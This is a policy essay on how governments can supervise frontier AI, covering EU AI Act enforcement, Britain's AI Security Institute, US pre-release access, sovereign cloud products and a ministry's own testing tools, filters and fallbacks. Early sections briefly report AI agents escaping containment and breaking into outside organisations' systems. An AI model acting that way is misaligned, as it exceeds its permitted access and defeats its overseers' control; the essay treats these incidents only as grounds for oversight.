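The AI Office is part of the European Commission. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. The Act does not require an outside tester, so the developer may do the testing itself.

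Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through four articles of the Act:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access through an interface or to the source code.
- Article 93 lets it require safety measures, or tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
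- Article 101 lets it fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, including for refusing access, but it could refuse AISI access without being fined.

The AI Office first used these powers over the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed in October that the office had sent both companies requests for information. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office's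 questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use.

As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents reached any organisation in the EU.

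The companies' best defence may be that the incidents happened during research. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether this exemption covers the escapes. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase most naturally describes a planned trial, and neither company planned for its agents to attack anyone. If the companies win this argument, the office will have little power over the research stage, where the escapes occurred, despite its strong powers over products.

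The office also gained its legal powers before it had much capacity to test. Schwab and colleagues report that the Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity, including for cyber security, by 2027. Until then the office will probably depend heavily on hired experts and developers' own documents.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

In Britain, by contrast, AISI can test frontier models well but has no right to see them. In 2024 a Commons committee raised concerns about reports that developers had not given the institute some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. The government later agreed that Britain needed binding rules for the most powerful models and promised to give AISI a basis in law. However, SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says the change was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary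 work with developers, so it might not have included a power to demand anything.

Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding rules in Britain that relate to general-purpose AI. All are in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

Two parliamentary committees called for more in autumn 2026. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to risk. Its main concerns are discrimination, privacy and the lack of redress for people harmed by AI, and it objects that developers can pass liability to the less powerful organisations that use their systems. Such a regulator would help a patient whose letter the health ministry's model had misfiled,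 but it would not necessarily give AISI access to the next frontier model.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to obtain models, verify developers' safety claims independently or halt a release. The committee also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. This is probably the most serious gap, because AISI's findings matter most when the developer does not accept them.

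On 29 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies were using AI to build their next models. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, according to the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though they were "highly uncertain". They also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

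Burnham responded with the proposed Manchester Compact, which he hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
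- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would involve the home governments of most frontier developers. But the announcement does not name a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the agreement. In the UK, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, so the institute depends on their consent. The one bill he promised, on cyber security, is aimed at essential services, data centres and IT providers.

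Other British regulators can sometimes act in the meantime. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's incidents, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Such a regulator already has legal powers, but it can use them only for the harms its law covers. If a model helped someone design a weapon without mishandling anyone's personal data, the Office would have little to investigate.

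### The American framework

American supervision is also voluntary on paper. The June executive order on pre-release access disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

After the government's June order against Anthropic and its request that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6, developers are unlikely to treat its next request as optional.

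The administration has not published the framework, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. AISI and the institutes of other allies therefore cannot look up whether the framework allows a developer to send them a model.

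**Powers over developers in the EU, Britain and the United States**

| | EU AI Office | AISI | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The AI Act | None for access to models | An executive order on voluntary access; export-control law |
| Access to models | Can demand it | By agreement | By agreement, up to 30 days before release |
| Power to stop a model | Can restrict or withdraw it in the EU | None | Has used export controls and informal requests |
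| Penalty for refusal | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | None | None under the framework; penalties for breaking export controls |
| Public criteria | In the Act | None that bind developers | Framework unpublished |

The American government has the most practical power of the three, because most frontier developers have their staff and offices in the United States. The rules it operates under are also the least visible.

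### What a public supervisor would need

A country that wanted to supervise AI properly would need to give its supervisor different powers for each of the five tasks.

**Powers and means for each task**

| Task | Legal power | Practical means |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Demand a model, with safeguards off and internal access where needed | Specialists, computing power and secure facilities |
| Watch | Require developers and users to report incidents by a deadline | Staff who compare reports from different companies |
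| Restrict | Set conditions on a release, such as a filter or a limited group of customers | Tests that show whether the condition works |
| Stop | Order a developer to suspend or withdraw a model | A contact at the developer at all hours, and a fallback for essential services |
| Investigate | Order a company to keep logs and old model versions, and question its staff | Investigators, and legal protection for whistleblowers |

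A supervisor's power to demand access to a model must include enough time to test it. If a law only required access "before release", a developer could comply by providing the model the evening before. The law should also define access, including whether it covers the model's reasoning text.

Monitoring depends on collecting reports from many places and reading them together. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents. Only six set a deadline in hours or days, and 19 named no consequence for failing to report. They found no body in the sample responsible for combining reports from different developers and users. If ten hospitals each noticed one misfiled letter after the same update, each might reasonably call it bad luck, but a supervisor with all ten reports could ask the developer what had changed.

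Testers also need funds that ministers and companies cannot easily withdraw. Britain's latest Budget put another £500 million towards AI security, but this has to cover testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. A government could fix its institute's budget for five years or charge developers a compulsory fee. The fee would be safer than free credits because a company could not cancel it after an embarrassing report.

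If the supervisor tests a model on the developer's computers, the developer may learn the test questions. If the supervisor uses its own machines, it avoids that problem but has to protect an unreleased model from thieves and stop the model from getting out, as AISI's own incident in July showed. A small country might do better to rent time in an ally's secure facility than to build a poor one.

A supervisor has to be able to act before an open-weight model is published, because an order to stop comes too late once people have downloaded the weights. This is why the British committee listed "irreversible release" as a separate gap. Halting a training run abroad is harder still, because only the developer's home government can reliably force it to stop.

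### Enforcing an order against a company abroad

The business committee notes that most developers of advanced models are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A country can still put pressure on them through whatever they have or want within its borders. It can require a developer to appoint a local representative who must answer for it, as the EU does. It can also fine the local subsidiary, forbid public bodies to buy from the company, or order data centres on its territory to stop running a model.

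The strength of these measures depends on how much the developer earns in the country. Suppose a developer makes €10 million a year in profit in the health ministry's country, and the country threatens to fine it €600 million for refusing to let examiners see a model's internal workings. The developer would probably leave. The country's hospitals would stop using the model, but its examiners would still not have seen inside it. A small country can therefore stop a model's use at home much more easily than it can force a developer to give examiners access.

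The EU has a far larger market, so a developer has more to lose by leaving. Smaller countries could gain some of that leverage by accepting the AI Office's findings or by making joint demands. Even the EU may struggle if the developer's home government sides with the developer, which is the main reason Leicht doubts European enforcement.

A ban in one country also does little to stop attackers in other countries. If Britain had ordered OpenAI to withdraw GPT-6.2 Astra from British customers, a criminal abroad could still have tried to use it against a British hospital. National powers work best for models that a country's own hospitals and offices use. When a foreign model endangers people everywhere, a country has to persuade the government of the developer's home country to act.

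### One body or two

Some people want to give these powers to the existing institutes. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards for frontier models. It has a similar plan for the American institute, which it would move out of the Commerce Department and give permanent authority in law.

An agency that both judges evidence and enforces its decisions could act on a fault as soon as it finds one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, shows that one agency can do both. It had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025, and it can recall a product or withdraw its authorisation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the FDA's accountability as strong, partly because of these powers. But the FDA is weaker evidence about frontier models, because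 most of those devices do one narrow job that reviewers can still assess, and none used generative AI.

The Tony Blair Institute, by contrast, argues in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* for making AISI an independent technical body that does not regulate. AISI would develop the science of testing, promote common standards and support outside assessors.

The best reason to separate testing from enforcement is that companies tell a tester more when it cannot punish them. India has accepted this reasoning for incident reports. Schwab and colleagues note that its guidelines propose a national AI incident database in which a report carries no threat of penalty. Events in 2026 also offer some support, as AISI received a Mythos model about two months before Anthropic offered the EU access. The comparison is weak, however, because the AI Office did not have its enforcement powers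 until August and AISI had spent years building relationships with developers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset. A regulator has to write decisions, answer lawyers and defend appeals, which leaves its specialists less time to test models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help set standards for private testing firms while the UK Accreditation Service certifies those that meet them. This would let AISI influence many more tests than it runs.

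Having separate bodies for testing and regulation slows decisions. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of AISI's tests. If the testers had found a reason to delay the launch, a separate regulator would have had only days to read their findings, hear OpenAI's reply and decide.

A law could deal with this by letting AISI order a short pause, perhaps of 14 days, on a few listed grounds, such as a model giving serious help with biological weapons. The regulator would then have to confirm or lift the pause and publish its reasons. AISI would also have to refer to the regulator any serious fault that a developer refused to fix, but could keep minor faults confidential while the developer fixed them. This would preserve most of the cooperation AISI now gets. Developers might still become more guarded once AISI could delay a launch, so Parliament should keep the list of grounds short.

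Smaller countries may be unable to afford two new bodies. They could leave enforcement to existing regulators, such as the medical device regulator, and use their few specialists for testing and advice.

### How governments could misuse supervision

A government could also use any power in this design to serve its own interests. A supervisor that can order a developer to block bomb-making instructions can also order it to block criticism of a minister. Users might never learn of the order, because they would see only that the model had started avoiding certain subjects. Monitoring is similarly open to abuse, because the logs used to find faults may also show what named people have been asking.

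How public supervisors use their powers depends heavily on who decides which harms count. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. When Britain founded AISI, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* listed the concentration of "unaccountable power" and the malicious use of AI to undermine "societal trust" among its concerns. A responsible government would probably apply the concern about societal trust to organised deception, but a government under pressure could apply it to a newspaper.

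Britain narrowed AISI's mandate in February 2025, when it changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and announced that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name that June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the time that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He also assigned the renamed body to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

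These changes have benefits and drawbacks. An institute that stays out of arguments about speech is harder to turn into a censor, and its testers have plenty to do on cyber and biological risks. But ministers made the changes by announcement and could reverse them the same way. Dropping bias from AISI's work also left a gap, because the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AI harms are particularly acute for minority groups and that no single body coordinates the regulators responsible. And an institute whose job includes defending its country's companies against foreign rules has a conflict of interest when it assesses those companies.

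That last problem is a form of favouritism, and it does not require a corrupt official. A supervisor could repeatedly delay foreign models for 30 days while domestic competitors launched, citing security each time. A government that had paid for a national model might find it hard to publish a finding that the model was unsafe. The White House's reported policy of having American systems secured before allies' testers receive a model may be sensible, but it shows how easily security and national advantage can go together.

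Secrecy makes both kinds of misuse harder to detect. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a method for getting past a filter helps attackers. That reason does not justify keeping the American framework's scope or criteria secret. A developer could know that the government objected to its model without knowing which rule it had broken, and a competitor could not tell whether it had been treated the same way.

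The American experience suggests that governments should have such powers in law, although the usual conclusion from all this is that they should not have them. Washington had no law that licensed frontier models, so it used export controls and private requests, which came with fewer limits than a well-written safety law would have had. A government that wants to interfere can usually find a power to use. A law that lists the permitted grounds and requires written reasons at least gives a company something to challenge.

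### Checks on the supervisor

Rost applies a three-part test of accountability, taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens, to arrangements for governing AI. Outsiders must be able to see what a body does, a competent forum must be able to make it justify itself, and that forum must be able to impose consequences. The test works just as well for the supervisor itself. The American framework fails the first part because outsiders cannot read it.

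Courts can impose the clearest consequences. A developer can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine under the AI Act, and the start-up Legion went to court over the June export order. But judges need a decision to review. If an official phones a company with a request and the company complies, there may be no decision to cancel, and the people who lose access may not know whom to sue. A law could reduce this problem by requiring any restriction on a model to be in writing and open to a quick appeal.

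Parliaments can ask about matters that never reach a court. On 13 October the business committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put their evidence to representatives of four developers, and then questioned AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This was a good way to test the institute's account against those of people with different interests. But the committee cannot make the government follow its advice, and its members do not normally see secret test results. A small group of security-cleared members could examine those results and report publicly on whether the institute had acted within its mandate.

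Publication duties would make such questions easier to ask. The Prime Minister released AISI's letter the day after receiving it, but that was a political choice, and another Prime Minister might have kept it private. A supervisor could be required to publish, within a month of a model's launch, when it received the model, what kinds of risk it tested and whether it ordered any changes. An independent reviewer could check anything the supervisor withheld and anything companies redacted. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

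Who runs a public supervisor matters as much as the rules it follows. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether the government considered any conflict too serious to manage by recusal (stepping aside from certain decisions). ARIA does not supervise AI companies, but a similar arrangement at AISI would be much worse, because its head might have to recommend delaying a model made by their other employer.

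Fixed terms, parliamentary approval and a ban on dismissal over a finding would protect the head of an institute from ministers. Protection from companies needs different rules, such as a ban on staff doing outside work for developers and a waiting period before they can join one. But a long waiting period might discourage specialists at leading laboratories from joining the institute. It would make sense to apply the strictest rules to the few people who can delay or clear a release, and to let junior researchers move more freely if they declare their interests.

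All these checks depend on courts, parliaments and journalists being able to act independently. Where they cannot, national control of AI supervision would add to the power of a government that already faces few limits. Citizens there might be safer if the supervisor could test models and publish the results but had no power over what models may output. Joining a shared institute would also help, provided foreign partners could rerun the tests and publish a different conclusion.

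## Whether local hosting, open tools and sovereign products give control

A government with no power over a foreign developer can still obtain its own infrastructure and tools. Companies now sell data centres, cloud services and models that they call sovereign, and AISI offers free testing software that any ministry can run on its own machines. The government can judge each of these by which of the five supervisory tasks it could still carry out if the supplier stopped cooperating.

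### What sovereign products add

In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed the main products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI market as an answer to worries about sovereignty. The July study, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), relies on public information and leaves out the companies' other products.

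**Sovereign products in the Stanford survey**

| Product | Control it adds | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's "AI factories" | Computing power inside the country, often run by the national telecoms company | Nvidia's chips and software |
| Microsoft and Google clouds with "sovereignty controls" | Data stays in a chosen area; Microsoft's customers can hold their own encryption keys | An American company owns and runs the service |
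| Clouds run by a local partner on Microsoft or Google technology | A local company operates the service and decides who has access | American software and updates |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Separate infrastructure with staff who live in the EU | AWS owns it through German subsidiaries |
| Disconnected clouds from all three companies | The service runs without a link to the supplier's global network | The supplier's technology; some doubt about how complete the separation is |
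| OpenAI for Countries | OpenAI's models, adapted to local languages and, in some countries, run in local data centres | Customers cannot inspect or change the underlying model |

An AI factory is a ready-designed data centre with chips, networking and software. By June 2026 Nvidia had led or supported such projects in 25 countries. They give some local developers their first real access to AI chips. But a country that later wants to switch to AMD or Intel must rewrite much of its code, and both are American companies too. Nvidia reportedly earns about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, from sovereign AI, so it has good reason to promote it.

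OpenAI's 18 national programmes provide adapted access, education schemes or data centres. OpenAI says it is not trying to help countries own their models. If the health ministry joined one of these programmes, it would still have only black-box access.

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that sovereign products often shift dependence rather than end it. A country that moves from Amazon's cloud to an Nvidia data centre depends less on Amazon and more on Nvidia. Products that cover everything from chips to models can be the hardest to leave, because the customer would have to replace every layer at once. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), Meinhardt's co-author James Landay compares the problem to changing cable companies, except that the customer is a country and the service is its entire AI infrastructure.

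Smaller suppliers outside the United States also depend on American technology. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, sells Australian data centres and models but relies on Nvidia's chips. Most companies that build models for local languages start from American open-weight models.

Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and Landay consults for Google. The study's advice that governments accept some dependence on American suppliers suits those companies, but its main finding doesn't, which makes that finding more credible.

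### Foreign law and data stored at home

Storing data locally does not put it beyond the reach of American law. In 2016 a US appeals court held that Microsoft did not have to hand over data stored in Ireland that prosecutors wanted for a drugs case. Congress overrode that result in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which added a clause to Title 18 of the U.S. Code requiring providers to disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States.

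On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass data from French public bodies to the US government without French consent. According to heise's *Not sovereign*, Carniaux replied that he could not guarantee this under oath, and added that it had never happened. Microsoft checks every request and can refuse one that is formally unfounded, but it must obey a valid one and needs American permission before telling the customer.

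His answer has become a standard argument for leaving American cloud providers, although the power he described has limits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains that investigators who want the content of messages must show a judge probable cause to believe the data contains evidence of a specific crime. The department also lists France and Britain among the many countries that claim similar power over data stored abroad. In May 2026 the president of Microsoft France testified that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). Both the department and the company have an interest in playing down the danger, but neither claims that there is none.

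The CLOUD Act is mainly a threat to privacy. If an American court obtained ten patients' letters, the ministry would have a serious problem, but it could still test its model and switch it off. Laws that interrupt a service do more harm to supervision. According to the House of Lords Library, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never suspended its services to the court itself.

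In April 2026 testimony, Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, argued that encryption does not protect a customer against the CLOUD Act, and still less against a cut-off (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). This seems to contradict Microsoft's offer to let customers hold their own keys. A key that only the ministry holds can protect a letter in storage, but a hosted model normally has to read the letter to sort it.

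Strubel has more confidence in clouds that a European company runs on foreign technology. France certifies such services under the SecNumCloud standard, whose 1,200 checks cover ownership and governance as well as security. One certified provider, S3NS, belongs mainly to the French defence group Thales and uses Google's technology. Google told the National Assembly that it has an observer's seat at S3NS, with no vote or veto. Strubel considers this model a solid guarantee against foreign demands for data and cut-offs ordered by a foreign government. But he warned that nobody has an answer to a general loss of American or Chinese technology. Without updates, he said, Europe's position would quickly become untenable.

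A bill by French senators Wattebled, Uzenat and colleagues (2025), *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, would write this preference into public contracts. Buyers of cloud services for public data would have to set conditions that exclude the application of foreign laws like the CLOUD Act. A contract cannot exempt an American company from American law, so in practice the requirement would steer buyers towards companies like S3NS.

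### Tools that an organisation can run itself

A certified cloud can keep the health ministry's model running without anyone checking whether the model sorts letters correctly. To supervise the model, the ministry needs its own tests, filters, logs and stop switch.

AISI's free testing software, *Inspect*, divides a test into three parts: a dataset of questions and correct answers, a "solver" that puts each question to the model, and a "scorer" that marks the result. The ministry's dataset would be its 2,000 letters with the nurses' labels, and the scorer would only have to compare two words. By changing one setting, the ministry could run the same test on an OpenAI model, an Anthropic model or an open-weight model on its own server. Inspect saves the results in a folder on the user's computer by default.

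The ministry can therefore test a replacement before it needs one. Suppose 200 of the letters are urgent, and the current model misses 8 of them while a local open-weight model misses 14. Switching would mean missing about three more of every hundred urgent letters, and the ministry could plan for extra clerks to catch them. It can also repeat the test right after an update without asking the developer what has changed.

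The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Apollo Research, a specialist in AI testing, replaced its own testing framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and that METR, another specialist, built its testing platform on Inspect. A companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made tests. AISI has also released optstop, which can help organisations with little money by ending a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

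A filter model checks another model's inputs or outputs and flags anything that breaks a rule. Meta's Llama Guard, which anyone can download under Meta's licence, labels text as safe or unsafe against a list of hazards such as self-harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model from October 2025, applies a policy that the user writes. If the ministry later let its model draft replies to patients, the policy could forbid any draft that tells a patient to stop taking a medicine. Neither company can remove a copy that the ministry has already downloaded to its own server.

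Some of the best restrictions need no AI. The ministry could send every letter containing "chest pain" to a nurse, whatever label the model gives it. A programmer could write that rule in an afternoon, and it would work with any supplier.

The ministry also needs its own logs for investigations. When there are too many records to read, software can help search them, and AISI offers an open-source tool called Inspect Scout for analysing transcripts. The stop switch can be a setting in the ministry's own software. Staff should practise using it so that they remember who may use it and where the letters will then go.

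### What these tools still depend on

Dependence on foreign chips is the hardest to remove, but other dependences can cause trouble sooner. Meinhardt and colleagues note that American export controls delayed the Nvidia chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. A ministry that already has its chips could keep using them after a ban on new sales, but it would have trouble replacing broken ones or running a larger model.

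Updates become a problem sooner. Strubel told the inquiry that researchers and companies disclose about 50,000 software flaws a year, and that attackers exploit a third of them on the day of disclosure. A ministry that runs its own server has to install the fixes itself, or disconnect the server from the internet and accept the inconvenience. Open-source software has an advantage because other people can fix it if the original supplier stops. Inspect, for example, has more than 240 contributors. But attackers have also planted malicious code in open-source projects, and Strubel named two recent cases.

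The judging model, which marks open-ended answers, is easier to overlook. A test of drafted replies needs one, unlike the letter test, where each answer is a single label. If the judge is a foreign hosted model and becomes unavailable, the ministry can no longer mark the replies automatically.

The ministry can prepare for this by keeping an open-weight judge on its own server. It could have nurses mark 200 replies, run the hosted and local judges on the same replies, and see how often each agrees with the nurses. If the hosted judge agrees 92% of the time and the local one 85%, the local one may be good enough for routine checks, with nurses marking the doubtful cases. By doing this in advance, the ministry can also tell whether a later change in scores comes from the model or the new judge.

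Using these tools also requires people who understand them. Chatham House observes that countries often lack the skilled people to deploy and govern AI. It considers foreign open-source models significantly better for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, though still a possible source of dependence. Besides Inspect, AISI lists other requirements for serious testing, including a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to outside models, and enough computing power to host models. Its Engineering Playbook explains how it built this infrastructure, which saves other teams some of the work but does not train their staff.

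Even ANSSI, a well-staffed national agency, has this problem. Strubel said the agency depends on the cloud provider when it handles an incident in a cloud, and on the manufacturer when it investigates a phone. Where it lacks good alternatives, the agency writes its own tools and later publishes them as open source.

### If the supplier stopped cooperating

The table assumes that the supplier ends its service, updates and support on the same day. The middle column also assumes that a full copy of the model already runs inside the local or disconnected cloud.

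**Illustration: what the health ministry could still do**

| Task | Foreign hosted model, data stored at home | Closed model in a partner-run or disconnected cloud | Open-weight model and open tools on the ministry's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Only a replacement model | Yes, with black-box access | Yes, with white-box access |
| Watch | Nothing left to watch | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict | Nothing left to restrict | Yes, with existing filters | Yes, and it can retrain the filters |
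| Stop | The supplier has already done so | Yes | Yes, for its own copy |
| Investigate | From its own saved logs | From logs, and by rerunning the model while it still works | From logs, and by rerunning the saved model |

An Nvidia AI factory could belong in the right-hand column if it ran an open-weight model and the ministry had full access to it. If the factory ran only a closed model, the ministry would be no better off than in the middle column.

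The situation in the middle column would get worse with time. A closed system might run well for weeks, until a licence expired or someone found a security flaw that only the supplier could fix. With open tools, the ministry could fix the flaw itself or hire someone to do it, if it could find someone with the right skills.

Suppliers can also stop cooperating without ending the service. The developer might keep sorting letters but refuse to share logs, announce updates or answer questions about a mistake. The hosted customer then keeps far more than the table suggests, because its own tests, limits, logs and switch would still work, although it would have no access to the model's internal workings. The tools that protect against this kind of refusal are also the cheapest. Such a refusal needs no government order and may attract no publicity, so it is probably a more common danger than a sudden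 cut-off.

### How much to pay for a fallback

Protection against a complete interruption costs more, because the ministry needs another model, a machine to run it and staff who know how to use it. On financial grounds, a fallback is worth buying when

r × p × d × L > yearly cost of the fallback

Here p is the chance of an interruption in any year, d is its length in days, L is the loss for each day without the service, and r is the share of that loss that the fallback avoids.

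Suppose an interruption would last 19 days and cost the ministry £500,000 a day, or £9.5 million in total. If the chance of an interruption is one in ten each year (p = 0.1), the expected loss is £950,000 a year. A fallback that avoids 60% of that loss (r = 0.6) is worth up to £570,000 a year.

The 19 days come from a real event, the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, but the other three figures are invented for the example. The ministry could estimate its daily loss from the cost of extra clerks and delayed treatment, and it could measure r by running the fallback for a day. It has no good way to estimate p, because one withdrawal is little evidence of how often withdrawals happen.

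**How the limit changes with the chance of an interruption**

| Yearly chance (p) | Most that the ministry should pay a year |
|---|---|
| 1% | £57,000 |
| 5% | £285,000 |
| 10% | £570,000 |
| 20% | £1,140,000 |
| 50% | £2,850,000 |

Working backwards from a price is easier. If a supplier offers a fallback for £300,000 a year, the fallback pays for itself when p is above about 5.3%, or one interruption every 19 years. The ministry then only has to decide whether interruptions are likely to be more frequent than that.

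The type of fallback affects r. A second American hosted model would help if the first company had a technical fault, but one government order might cover both. If half of all interruptions hit both suppliers, r would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and the limit to £285,000. An open-weight model on a local server would avoid that problem. But Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, so a fallback would have prevented much less loss for a customer that could go back to one of them.

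The formula also works for a safety tool, with L as the cost of a day without checks. If unchecked sorting caused £20,000 of avoidable harm a day, with the other figures unchanged, a backup for the checking tool would be worth £22,800 a year. That might pay for running a spare judging model on a server the ministry already owns, but not for a specialist to look after it. Since the formula uses averages, a cautious ministry may reasonably pay more than the limit to avoid a rare disaster, especially one that could kill people.

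### Whether local tools are good enough

Critics of local tools can fairly argue that the developer's own tools are likely to be better. A developer can examine its model's internals and learn from attacks on many customers, while a downloaded filter processes only text and becomes outdated unless somebody retrains it. A ministry that replaced the developer's safeguards with its own might become more independent but less safe.

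But the ministry can use both. Suppose it lets the model draft replies, and the developer's filter catches 90 of every 100 harmful drafts while the local one catches 60. If the filters make unrelated mistakes, the local filter will catch 6 of the 10 harmful drafts that the developer's filter misses, and only 4 in 100 will reach a patient. If the local filter misses the same 10, it adds no protection. It will also stop some harmless drafts. If each filter wrongly stops 1% of these, the two together could stop almost 2%, and clerks would have nearly twice as many false alarms to review.

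The local filter should therefore check for errors the developer has no reason to look for, such as a draft that sends a patient to a clinic that closed last month.

If the developer's service ended, the ministry would have to rely on the weaker filter alone. In the example, 40 harmful drafts in every 100 would get through, which is far too many. The ministry could switch off reply drafting and use its fallback model only to sort letters until the service returned.

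Weak tools are most dangerous when staff trust them too much. Each month the ministry could mix 50 drafts with known faults into a test run and record which faults each filter caught. If the local filter never caught a fault that the developer's filter missed, the ministry could stop using the local filter daily and keep it for emergencies.
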